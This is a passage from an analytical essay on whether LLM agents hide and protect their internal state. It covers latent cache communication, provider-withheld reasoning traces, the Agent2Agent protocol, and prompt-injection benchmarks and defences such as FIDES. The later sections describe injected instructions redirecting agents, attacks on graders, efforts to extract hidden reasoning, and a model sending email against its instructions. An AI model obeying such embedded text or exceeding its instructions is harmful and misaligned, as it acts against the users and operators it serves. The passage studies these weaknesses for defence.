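where X is the question, Cₙ is the Receiver's own cache, Sₘ is the Sharer's cache at the paired layer m, and Fₙ is the fuser. Training changes only the fuser and leaves both models as they were. For the main experiments, Fu and colleagues trained it on 500,000 examples from a general dataset.

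The tests paired a small Receiver, Qwen3-0.6B, with three Sharers of between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, the Sharer wrote an analysis of the question and the Receiver read it. The cache method scored 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher on average than this text exchange, depending on the Sharer, and ran 1.5 to 14 times as fast.

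The largest speedup overstates the method's advantage, because the Sharer in that test often failed to follow instructions and wrote at great length. The smallest Sharer's result on a general knowledge test is a better guide. Communicating by text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, of which the Sharer spent 1,312 generating its analysis. The cache method took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fusion.

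Zou, Qiu and colleagues go further in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) and generate text only for the final answer. Their system, LatentMAS, can run a chain of four agents (planner, critic, refiner and solver) that all use the same model. The planner first processes the question and its instructions. When it would normally choose a word, the program instead takes the vector from the model's last layer, multiplies it by a matrix that converts it into the form of an input, and feeds it back into the model.

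After repeating this for up to 80 steps, the program copies the planner's cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's. The critic continues from there, and the process repeats down the chain until the solver writes the answer. The method requires no training.

Zou and colleagues tested agents that communicate without text, using five Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and programming. They report that a chain of these agents was 2.8% more accurate on average than the same chain communicating in text, produced 70.8% fewer output tokens and ran four times as fast. A second arrangement, in which three specialists report to a summariser, gained 4.6% in accuracy and ran 4.3 times as fast. With the Qwen3 models in the chain, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.6 points on school mathematics to a gain of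 5.4 points on a programming test.

### What gets through

Higher scores don't establish that one model passed information to the other. As a control, Fu and colleagues paired the Receiver with a copy of itself. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the Receiver scored 37.0% alone, 46.4% with its copy and 48.0% with a different model as Sharer, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowledge from a different model.

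Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether private information passes from one agent to another. They gave the sender a list of four invented pairs, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and asked the receiver which of four names went with a given word. The receiver never saw the list. With LatentMAS's transfer and Qwen3-8B, it answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender's list was irrelevant to the question, the receiver got about a quarter right, as expected from guessing. When they swapped in the cache from a different question, about 64% of the answers matched that question's list.

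The published Cache-to-Cache fuser failed the same test. Its accuracy was about 23% whether the receiver got the right cache or another question's. KVComm, which sends the cache from selected layers, fell in between. Its accuracy was about 32% with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one.

Even LatentMAS's benchmark gains are poor evidence of communication. On medical exam questions, which the receiver could attempt without help, Cheng and colleagues found that setting the cache to zero lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using the cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports more mixed results on harder mathematics. A latent message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, and a message generated from a different problem raised it by 8.3.

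Whether or not these systems outperform text, the premise about prompts fails if one agent's private information can reach another outside the prompt, and the invented pairs show that it can.

### Access and deployment

These methods all require a program to read numbers from inside one model and write them into another, which normally means running both models from their weights. Ramesh and Li state that their method will not work with black-box API access, so Maruyama's modules, which call their models as an outside service, could not use it.

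The models also have to match. LatentMAS uses the same model throughout, *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments in the same way, and Cache-to-Cache needs a fuser trained for the models it connects. An engineer who replaced the diagnosis agent's model in such a system might also have to replace the planning agent's model or train a new fuser.

The experiments with both cache methods used benchmark questions, and none of these papers reports a deployed system that sends information between agents this way. Liu, who reviewed the field up to July 2026, lists real-world deployment as an open problem.

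Operators already reuse caches, but not to pass information between agents. According to *Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026), common programs for running models, such as vLLM and SGLang, share cached values across requests. Agents with the same instructions or history can benefit from this, and *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) measures how such values are reused across a production fleet. Ordinary reuse only saves the second agent from recomputing values that its own prompt would have produced. It adds no information, so Liu separates it from messages between agents, and it is consistent with the premise that agents affect each other only through prompts.

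### Whether a cache is a prompt

A defender of the premise can reply that agents which exchange activations or caches are not prompt-based, so they cannot be counterexamples to a claim about prompt-based agents. This reply has some merit, since Henkel and colleagues were describing agents for industrial use, and a chain of models joined at the cache is an unusual design. Whether the reply works depends on what "prompt-based" means.

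If "prompt-based" means that other components can affect an agent only through prompts addressed to it, the premise is true by definition. But an engineer can't tell whether the agents in a particular factory meet that definition without tracing every database, file and machine they share. The words "by default" were supposed to make that work unnecessary.

A better definition is that the scaffold gives the model nothing except a prompt. An engineer can check this by reading the code that calls the model, and using a vendor's API normally guarantees it. This definition excludes LatentMAS, which gives the model more than a prompt, but few systems do that. It still includes Plantbot's modules and the agents in the maintenance factory, which affect each other in more common ways. In the factory, for example, the stock record still changes the diagnosis.

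The defender could instead stretch "prompt" to include the cache, treating it as a prompt that another agent has already processed. *Agent Primitives* assumes that a model's next words depend on the stored keys and values and not on the text as such, which makes text just the usual way of filling the cache. Zou and colleagues also state a theorem that an agent produces the same output whether it receives its predecessor's cache or the predecessor's outputs directly.

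But the outputs in that theorem include the vectors that the planner generated in place of words, which are part of its internal state. If those vectors count as a prompt, an agent that receives only prompts can still receive part of another agent's internal state. The premise that agents affect each other only through prompts would still hold, but it would no longer support the conclusion that prompting hides what goes on inside an agent.

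## Who can read an agent's state and reasoning

Henkel and colleagues' second premise is that other components cannot directly access the model's internal states, reasoning traces or strategy at runtime. Whether that is true depends on who is trying to read what. In the maintenance factory, the planning agent cannot see how the diagnosis agent concluded that a bearing was worn. But the program that runs both agents may hold the diagnosis agent's entire reasoning trace, and the company that sells access to the model may have a copy on its servers.

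An agent's strategy can be spread across its instructions, its reasoning trace and its weights, so who can read the strategy depends on who can read each of these. If an engineer told the purchasing agent to compare three suppliers before ordering, that strategy is in its instructions. The agent may also write a plan in its reasoning trace. If it favours well-known brands because of its training, only the weights contain that preference.

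### Six kinds of state and five readers

The tables below describe the factory when a single program, the orchestrator, runs all three agents. It stores their text, composes their prompts and calls the model. A peer agent is either of the other two. The developer is the team that built the system, the model provider is the company that trained the model, and the outside auditor is someone, such as a safety inspector, who works for neither.

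"Yes" means a reader's ordinary role already provides access. "Via developer" and "via provider" mean the reader gets access only if that party grants it or builds a connection.

With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, running on the factory's own computers:

| State | Peer agent | Orchestrator | Developer | Model provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Via developer | Via developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
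| Activations | Via developer | Via developer | Yes | Via developer | Via developer |
| Instructions | Via developer | Yes | Yes | Via developer | Via developer |
| Conversation history | Via developer | Yes | Yes | Via developer | Via developer |
| Stored memory | Via developer | Yes | Yes | Via developer | Via developer |
| Reasoning trace | Via developer | Yes | Yes | Via developer | Via developer |

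With a closed model, which the factory can use only through the provider's paid interface:

| State | Peer agent | Orchestrator | Developer | Model provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Via provider | Via provider | Via provider | Yes | Via provider |
| Activations | Via provider | Via provider | Via provider | Yes | Via provider |
| Instructions | Via developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via developer |
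| Conversation history | Via developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Via developer |
| Stored memory | Via developer | Yes | Yes | Only what enters a prompt | Via developer |
| Reasoning trace | Summary, via developer | Summary at most | Summary at most | Yes | Summary, via developer |

A developer who runs an open-weight model can read its activations, but has to add code that records them before the call ends. An auditor who has the saved text of a call can download the same weights and recompute the activations later. With a closed model, every prompt passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can read everything in it. How long the provider keeps the text depends on the contract and the settings. OpenAI, for instance, lets developers turn off response storage.

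The entry "via provider" appears only in the table for the closed model. If the factory runs an open-weight model itself, only the connections its developers have set up limit what the planning agent can see of its peers.

The entries for peer agents describe the default. Agents in Plantbot and BIGMAS have a shared store. The premise holds for a peer agent only if nobody has built such a connection.

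The entries for the orchestrator describe a program. If the orchestrator also contains a language model, as in the production line of Köhle and colleagues, that model receives only what the program puts in its prompt. If a developer runs each agent as a separate service with its own storage, the orchestrator can read no more than a peer can.

### Why the calling program has the text

In both tables, the orchestrator can read the instructions, the conversation history and the stored memory. It has to, because the model retains nothing between calls. OpenAI tells developers who manage a conversation themselves to resend the original input and all earlier output items with each new request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for developers using the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models, likewise describes a mode in which the caller passes the full history every time.

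Whenever the orchestrator calls the model about pump 7, it sends the diagnosis agent's instructions, the alarm and every tool result so far, so it must have all of this text. Prompting therefore gives the program that composes the prompts access to most of an agent's state, although Henkel and colleagues credit prompting with hiding that state.

Both companies also offer a mode in which their servers store the history and the caller sends only a new message and a reference to the previous response. Even then, the calling program has sent or received every visible part of the conversation and could have saved it.

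The premise is true of a closed model's weights and activations, which nobody in the factory can read, and it is fair to read it as covering only the model's internal states. But that reading leaves out the agent's instructions and histories, which are outside the model and which engineers would usually look at first. For example, when the diagnosis agent wrongly blamed a misaligned shaft, the cause of its mistake was in its full prompt, which contained the part number of a bearing that was not yet in the pump. An engineer could find the error by reading the prompt, without reading any activations.

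Builders also have practical reasons to keep this text readable. Henkel and colleagues themselves observe that practical designs often rely on observability, which is operators' ability to follow what a system is doing. An orchestrator that discarded its agents' prompts or blocked access to them would make this much harder.

### What closed providers return

A reasoning trace is also text, but the calling program doesn't always receive it. The program can receive the trace if the model is open-weight. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to serve the company's open-weight gpt-oss models to other programs. For one common interface, it recommends including the raw trace in a response field called `reasoning`, unless the caller asks to exclude it.

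OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw trace of the models they host. What they return in its place is a summary, an encrypted copy, or both, with different defaults:

- OpenAI includes a summary only if the request asks for one, and may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can use summaries with the latest models.
- Google returns only the final output by default and adds summaries on request. Some steps have no summary at all, for example when the model reasoned very little.
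- Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide to the feature, describes a field that can contain a summary or stay empty. Summaries were the default up to Claude Opus 4.6, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 leave the field empty unless the developer changes a setting. No setting returns the raw trace.

All three companies charge for every token in the trace, including those the customer never sees. A developer can therefore know that the diagnosis agent's model wrote 9,000 tokens of reasoning about pump 7 without being able to read any of them.

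The summary is a rewording of the reasoning, not an excerpt. At Anthropic, a different model writes it, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. An engineer who reads the summary therefore gets a second-hand account of the raw trace, and even that trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

The encrypted copy exists because the model has no memory. A model that stops to request a tool needs its earlier reasoning when it continues, and the provider may not have kept it. In Anthropic's version, a diagnosis that needs vibration readings would go as follows:

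1. The orchestrator sends the alarm about pump 7.
2. The model reasons, then requests the readings. The response contains the request and an encrypted copy of the reasoning.
3. The orchestrator fetches the readings and sends them back along with the encrypted copy, which it must not alter.
4. Anthropic's server decrypts the copy and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt, and the model continues from there.

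The orchestrator therefore stores and delivers part of the prompt without being able to read it. This is the main exception to the rule that whoever composes a prompt can read it. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) notes that the unreadable data differs from the reasoning text that ChatGPT displays, which is only a summary. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, came across the same arrangement in logs that Anthropic's coding agent had saved on his disk. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found only a 600-character string.

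The encrypted copy works like Morris's seal, because only a key holder can open it, and like his trademark, because Anthropic uses it to check that Claude generated the reasoning.

A model can sometimes read another model's reasoning even when the developer cannot. If a developer moves a conversation from Claude Opus 5.5 to the more capable Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own platform, the new model receives the old one's reasoning from earlier turns. If the conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the server drops that reasoning. OpenAI lets models share reasoning only within the same family, and not when the conversation moves to a less capable model.

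A developer might try to get around these restrictions by asking the model to write out its reasoning in its reply. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse, and its interface has a category for such refusals, `reasoning_extraction`. So the restriction covers the reply as well as the separate reasoning field.

### The reasons for withholding reasoning

Anthropic says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". Its separate reason for leaving out even the summary is that the answer starts to arrive sooner, because the server doesn't have to send the reasoning first. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older models o3 and o4-mini, attributes the use of summaries to "safety". Neither company specifies in these documents what misuse or danger it means.

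OpenAI's server removes the encrypted copies from a request if the developer has switched to another model family, a weaker model or another organisation's account. OpenAI calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation", which means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Reasoning traces are especially useful for distillation because they contain the steps as well as the answer.

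Google's guide gives no reason for withholding raw reasoning, but Google employees have given some elsewhere. According to VentureBeat, Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, called the switch to summaries "purely cosmetic" and said that very few users of the Gemini app read the model's thoughts. That explains the design of a consumer app better than a restriction on developers. Google's security staff have a stronger motive. TechInformed reports that they regard distillation by outsiders as a threat to intellectual property, and that they stopped a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Android Authority adds that Google adjusted its protections in response and attributes most such attempts to private companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage.

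Protection against imitators is the best-supported of these explanations, since two of the three companies mention the threat and Google has described an actual attempt. The providers want to keep the traces from competitors, which has nothing to do with how the agents in a factory should interact. The planning agent loses access to the diagnosis agent's reasoning as a side effect.

Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that researchers recovered hidden reasoning from the encrypted copies that most providers return.

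### The same prompts with and without the trace

Prompting a model does not in itself hide its reasoning. OpenAI's hosted models and gpt-oss both take prompts and write a trace before they answer, and developers can reach both through the same kind of interface, but they get the raw trace only from gpt-oss. OpenAI says the hosted models will not offer it "for the time being", a policy the company could change.

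Google changed its policy on showing Gemini's reasoning. *Massive Regression*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, concerns the disappearance of detailed reasoning from AI Studio, the website where developers try out Gemini. A member of the Google team replied that when the company removed raw thoughts from its programming interface, it deliberately left them in AI Studio because they were useful to developers. He could also imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement" in the long term, as systems grow more complex and people need to trace what they do. Developers prompted Gemini both before and after the change, so the use of prompts cannot explain why the reasoning disappeared.

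McCanna writes that Anthropic customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning. If so, two companies could send identical prompts to the same model, and only the one with the agreement could read the full reasoning.

The premise holds for reasoning traces in some systems but not in others. If the factory's orchestrator calls gpt-oss in the recommended way, it directly receives each agent's raw reasoning while the system is running. The premise is then false, because the orchestrator is a component. If the orchestrator calls a closed model, the provider withholds the raw trace, so the premise is true of that trace.

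Henkel and colleagues could reply that hidden reasoning is still normal because builders usually choose closed models. They may well be right. Their survey lists dependence on outside providers among the problems reported in its publications, which suggests that a fair number of the systems use hosted models. But hidden reasoning would then be normal because of the current market for models, which could shift. The surveyed publications most often call for future work on model tuning, open-weight alternatives and models that can run locally, a theme that accounts for 13 of 98 mentions. If industrial builders follow that advice, their orchestrators will be able to read more reasoning than they can now, although the agents will still communicate through prompts.

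### Agent2Agent hides state on purpose

Some designers have set out to hide an agent's internal state from other agents. The clearest example is the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies find each other and delegate work. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and more than 150 organisations now support the protocol.

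An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from 2025, lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles. Agents are supposed to collaborate based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The newer version keeps this wording. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents the principle as a way to preserve privacy and intellectual property.

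Suppose the manufacturer of pump 7 runs a diagnosis agent on its own servers, and the factory uses it through this protocol. The factory's orchestrator sends a message with the alarm and receives a task identifier. It can then request the task's status or have the manufacturer's server send updates. The status might change from submitted to working to completed, and the orchestrator then receives the output, a report of a worn bearing. It never sees which model the manufacturer uses, what tools the agent called or what notes the agent keeps about other customers' pumps.

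In terms of the tables, the orchestrator is now in the position of a peer agent, because another company runs the agent's scaffold and stores its text. The manufacturer's engineers can still read all of that text. If they use a closed model, its provider can also read at least the text that enters a prompt.

The protocol supports this arrangement with a fixed list of operations. A client can send a message; retrieve, list or cancel tasks; subscribe to updates; and fetch a description of the agent. No operation fetches the agent's memory or reasoning. A client can request a task's history, but this contains messages the two sides exchanged, and the agent that did the work determines which of them to keep. Prompting alone provides no such explicit interface.

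The protocol also has a status for tasks that an agent has declined, so the manufacturer's agent still chooses its own actions, as Jennings and Wooldridge wanted.

The principle lets an agent hide its plans but doesn't enforce this. The agent can still describe them in a message, since messages can contain any text. The factory can't check that the agent has told it everything relevant. If the manufacturer wants customers to see its agent's reasoning, it can include the trace in the final report and still follow the protocol.

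Agent2Agent is therefore good evidence that text-based agents can be encapsulated, at least in the sense of hiding their state and reasoning. It is weaker evidence that they are encapsulated by default, because its designers made hiding an explicit principle, gave the protocol operations that fit that principle, and intended it for agents run by separate organisations.

### What an agent card publishes

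The manufacturer's agent must reveal something about itself so that the factory can find it. The protocol requires each agent to have an agent card, a short file that other programs can read before they send the agent any work. The card includes the agent's name, provider and network address, the way to log in, and the types of data the agent accepts and returns. It also includes a description of the agent and a list of its skills, each with its own description and, optionally, example requests.

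Google's specification includes a sample card for an invented route planner. One of the skills listed is finding the best driving route in current traffic, and one example request is for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco's airport that avoids tolls. A card for the pump manufacturer's agent might list "vibration diagnosis" as a skill, with "Pump 7 has been vibrating since this morning. What is the likely cause?" as an example.

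The definition behind the survey's argument requires an agent to hide its inner states, functions, goals and strategies. An agent card meets this requirement only partly. It keeps the inner states and strategies private, because it has no fields for the agent's memory, model or plans, but it makes the functions public in a list of skills. Ghumare notes that other agents read this list when they choose where to send a task.

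An agent's goals can be partly public and partly private. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, says that the card's description should help users and other agents understand the agent's purpose. The card for the manufacturer's agent would therefore mention that it finds faults in pumps. But the manufacturer may also have instructed the agent to recommend the company's replacement parts whenever possible, and the card doesn't have to include that instruction.

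The most prominent protocol for opaque agents thus publishes one of the four things that should be hidden under the definition, and part of another. This supports the narrower reading of the definition, under which an agent need not hide the services it offers or the goals it has published. The agent's provider also uses the card to state which facts other components may rely on, which a bare prompt interface leaves unspecified.

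Providers can disclose more to some readers than to others. Ghumare recommends leaving the basic card public, since new clients cannot discover an agent whose card requires a login. The specification allows an extended card, with more details, for logged-in clients.

### Encapsulated, opaque or secret

The Agent2Agent documents call an agent "opaque" if outsiders cannot see how it works. The manufacturer's own engineers may understand its scaffold, instructions and stored notes perfectly well, so in stricter terms this is hiding rather than opacity. Both also differ from secrecy, which means that somebody who could disclose information withholds it from other people. One can test for each separately:

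- **Encapsulation**, as far as hiding goes: can another component read the information with its normal permissions?
- **Opacity**: would a competent engineer with full access still struggle to understand it?
- **Secrecy**: is somebody keeping it from people who would like to have it?

The planning agent's notes can be encapsulated without being opaque or secret. Suppose the factory keeps them in a database that only this agent and the engineers can open, so the purchasing agent can't read them. The notes are still in plain English, and the factory shows them to any inspector who asks.

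Activations can be opaque without being encapsulated or secret. Suppose the factory runs an open-weight model and writes all its activations to a file that every component and visitor can open. Anyone could read the exact numbers, but hardly anyone could tell from them why the model diagnosed a worn bearing rather than a misaligned shaft. Ramesh and Li's program used activations to pass on Alice's location, and nobody had to work out how they represented Greece. Researchers can interpret some activations, so opacity is a matter of degree, but access alone does not remove it.

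The purchasing agent's instructions can be secret without being encapsulated or opaque. For example, a plainly worded file might authorise the agent to pay up to 15% above list price for urgent repairs. Every agent in the factory can read the file, but the company keeps it from suppliers. This secrecy is fragile because outsiders can sometimes infer hidden instructions from an agent's outputs. A supplier who sees the agent accept every urgent offer up to 15% above list price and reject everything higher can guess the rule.

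A closed model's raw reasoning trace is hidden, because no component of the factory can read it, and secret, because the provider withholds it from the factory's engineers. Much of it is probably ordinary language that the engineers could follow if the provider released it. The model's weights are also hidden and secret, but they are opaque too, so releasing them would make them hardly any easier to understand.

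## Whether an agent's state is protected from incoming messages

Henkel and colleagues argue only that an agent's state is hidden, which leaves open whether it is also protected from the messages the agent receives.

### A guarded update and an appended message

An object can refuse a change that would make its state invalid. One simple way to program this is to compute the new state first and keep it only if the invariant holds. A plain agent has no such step. Its scaffold adds the message to the context, which is the text it will send to the model in the next call:

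```
Object with state s and invariant INV:
    receive(m):   s' = update(s, m)
                  if INV(s') then s = s' else refuse

Agent with context c:
    receive(m):   c = c + m
                  next action = model(c)
```

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic agent in the same way. The agent's program appends the latest message to the history, sends the whole history to the model and makes whatever tool call the model requests. The prompt is therefore both the agent's interface and much of its working state, so anyone allowed to use the interface can write directly into that state.

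Some of that state is safe anyway. Messages don't change the weights, and appending text erases nothing, so the agent's original instructions stay in the context word for word. But the model's next action depends on the whole context, so new text can still change the effect of earlier text. In the formal model of Ji and colleagues, an agent's own replies and tool requests also join its context, so a message that changes one reply can influence later calls through that reply.

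An agent can still decline a request, as Jennings wanted, but the refusal comes from the same model that has just processed the request. An object's check, in contrast, runs in code that the caller's data cannot rewrite.

### A sentence in a supplier's data sheet

Suppose the orchestrator has told the purchasing agent to buy a bearing for pump 7 at the lowest price. The agent fetches data sheets from three suppliers, and one sheet contains the sentence "Always order the matching seal kit with this bearing." The supplier wrote it for human customers, but the model follows it like any other instruction. The agent orders the bearing, along with a seal kit that nobody at the factory asked for.

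The agent's objective has changed from the lowest price to the lowest price plus whatever this supplier recommends. If the agent also saves a note that the bearing needs a kit, the change will persist even after the data sheet is no longer in the prompt, because the scaffold will put the note into later prompts.

It is hard to see what check on the message would have prevented this. The agent should respond to data sheets, for example by choosing another bearing if one says that the supplier no longer makes the current one. The sentence about the seal kit is useful information about what the supplier recommends, and does harm only if the agent follows it as a command. An invariant that ruled out the harm would have to restrict what the model will do with the text, which ordinary code cannot determine by inspecting the text.

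Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give an example from a simulated email program. Phi-3-medium was instructed to summarise emails and never to act on requests inside them. When an email about a team-building event asked the recipient to confirm receipt, the model called the function that sends email, although nobody was attacking the program.

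When somebody plants such a sentence on purpose, security researchers call it prompt injection. The weakness is the same in both cases.

### How well models separate instructions from data

Zverev and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the weakness. They treat a model g as a function of two inputs, an instruction s and some data d. They then take a further instruction x, the probe, and compare what the model does when x is part of the data with what it does when x is part of the instruction:

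`sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]`

D measures how much the two output distributions differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that only joined its two inputs would score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the researchers used probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score includes only examples in which the model answers the probe when it is in the instruction. It is the percentage of these in which the model does not answer the same probe when it is in the data.

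On 9,160 examples, the nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 20.8%, well below the older GPT-3.5 at 56.6%. The test put the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it placed the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. With a prompt that explained which part was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the test examples. The average for the seven open models rose only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights with further training, raised that average to 95.5%, but the models then answered only 50.0% of the probes they should have answered, down from 67.8%.

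Part of the explanation is that a model turns a token into the same list of numbers whether it comes from an instruction or a data sheet, so the model has to infer the difference from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed this by rotating the numbers for every data token by a fixed angle, then training the models on ordinary instructions. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of standard models with the same training. On one set of injection tests, the average success rate of attacks fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. A factory that rents a closed model cannot modify it this way.

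A more recent benchmark is closer to the purchasing agent's situation. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a user's task and an instruction in the output of a tool. In the tests with a simulated shop assistant, the instruction was in a product description that the model had to fetch to do its job. A model passed if it did not follow the instruction. The average pass rate was 69.6%, against 98.3% on similar tasks with nothing planted in the tool's output. Some tests also included a warning to the model about tool output:

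| Model | All tests (%) | No warning (%) | Detailed warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 97.2 | 93.7 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.0 | 84.2 | 99.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.9 | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.2 | 31.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 76.2 |

These scores cannot be compared with those from 2024 because the tests differ, but they show that an agent's resistance to stray instructions now depends heavily on its model. If an engineer replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen 3 in the purchasing agent and kept the same prompts, the agent would lose nearly all of that resistance.

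Resistance also varied with the kind of instruction planted. Models resisted unauthorised actions, such as purchases, 77.7% of the time on average, but resisted changes to the language or format of their answer only 49.8% of the time. They resisted instructions to misreport what the tool had returned in 45.4% of cases. In the factory, the planning agent would receive such an error as an ordinary report.

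Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score against instructions that the researchers built from templates. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) used an automated search that kept revising the attack text to find what worked on each model. They tested whether presenting an untrusted answer as a tool result would protect a model that was grading it. OpenAI's published rules give tool results the least authority of any input. Of 60 comparisons across seven models, presenting the answer this way made attacks more successful in 29 and less successful in one, with no clear difference in the other 30.

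Some models, including GPT-5.4, became more vulnerable when the developer presented untrusted text as a tool result. When GPT-5.4 graded school mathematics, attacks succeeded 2% of the time with a plain warning about the answer, and 63% of the time when the developer also presented the answer as a tool result. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn in training to rely on what tools return. Marking text as untrusted did not guarantee protection, because the model still had to interpret the mark.

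### Whether better models could remove the weakness

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone will completely eliminate prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can stop this by sending their own command separately from the name, so that the database never interprets the name as a command. A language model can't make that separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. The post therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf.

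David C presents this as a strong likelihood, and he might be too pessimistic about later models. ASIDE shows that researchers can add the built-in mark that current designs lack. But even a very good model would not match an object's invariant, which holds after any number of calls. Suppose that each data sheet with a stray instruction has an independent 1% chance of redirecting the purchasing agent. After 100 such sheets, the chance that at least one has redirected the agent is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

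An attacker can also keep trying until something works. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks got past a combination of two training-based defences every time, and 12 other defences almost as easily.

### Putting the gate outside the model

A defender of encapsulated agents can reasonably reply that the model doesn't have to protect itself. An object's methods and the programming language protect its data fields, and the scaffold could do the same for a model. David C recommends safeguards of this kind, which don't depend on the model's judgement. Engineers have four main ways to build them.

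**Typed messages** restrict what a sender can say. If suppliers send a part number, a price and a delivery date in fixed fields, there is no field for the sentence about the seal kit, and ordinary code can reject a negative price. The factory also loses any other information it would have got from the data sheet.

Separate contexts keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. A second model, which has no tools, reads the data sheets and answers questions about them. The main model uses those answers or only passes them on.

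**Permissions outside the model** limit the damage when a model follows the wrong instruction. In Ji and colleagues' system, engineers give each agent, tool and database a set of attributes and write rules about which paths between them are acceptable. A program traces the paths, including those that run through several agents, and blocks a forbidden action or asks the user. The system stopped every attack in two sets of tests, and its agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones. Agents in an earlier design, IsolateGPT, completed up to 34% fewer.

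**Labels** record where information came from and who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label, so trusted text joined with untrusted text becomes untrusted. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace which inputs influenced which part of a model's output, so the whole output has to carry the labels of everything in the prompt. One untrusted data sheet can therefore make everything the agent writes afterwards untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists choosing which parts of a context to label separately as an open problem.

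### FIDES, step by step

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines labels, separate contexts and a check outside the model, and its design also allows for typed answers. With FIDES, the purchase of the bearing could go like this:

1. The agent fetches the three data sheets. The program around the tool labels them untrusted, while the orchestrator's instruction is trusted.
2. Adding the sheets to the context would make it untrusted. FIDES therefore stores them as variables and shows the main model only the variables' names.
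3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to compare the sheets and name the cheapest supplier. It specifies that the answer must be A, B or C, and the program prevents the second model from producing anything else.
4. The main model looks at the answer. Its context is now untrusted, but the label also records that the untrusted part is only a choice from a short list.
5. The main model requests an order for one bearing from supplier B. Before the order goes out, ordinary code compares the labels with the factory's policy, which could accept a choice from a short list. If the main model had opened the full data sheets, the code would have blocked the order.

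The sentence about the seal kit can still influence the second model, perhaps enough to make it choose the wrong supplier. However, it cannot add a seal kit to the order, because the letter B cannot specify one.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an agent with no defences and none succeeded against FIDES. The benchmark's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and concluded they were not real injections. These tests did not use the typed answers in step 3.

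When the researchers turned off only the check in step 5, 21 injections succeeded, because nothing then stopped the main model from opening an untrusted variable and continuing. That result may depend on the model and the details of the design. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that two related systems resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo even without their policies, so this part of the benchmark can no longer measure what a policy adds.

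### What the boundary costs

The price of this security was a large share of the work. With no attack under way, the agents completed these percentages of their tasks:

| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
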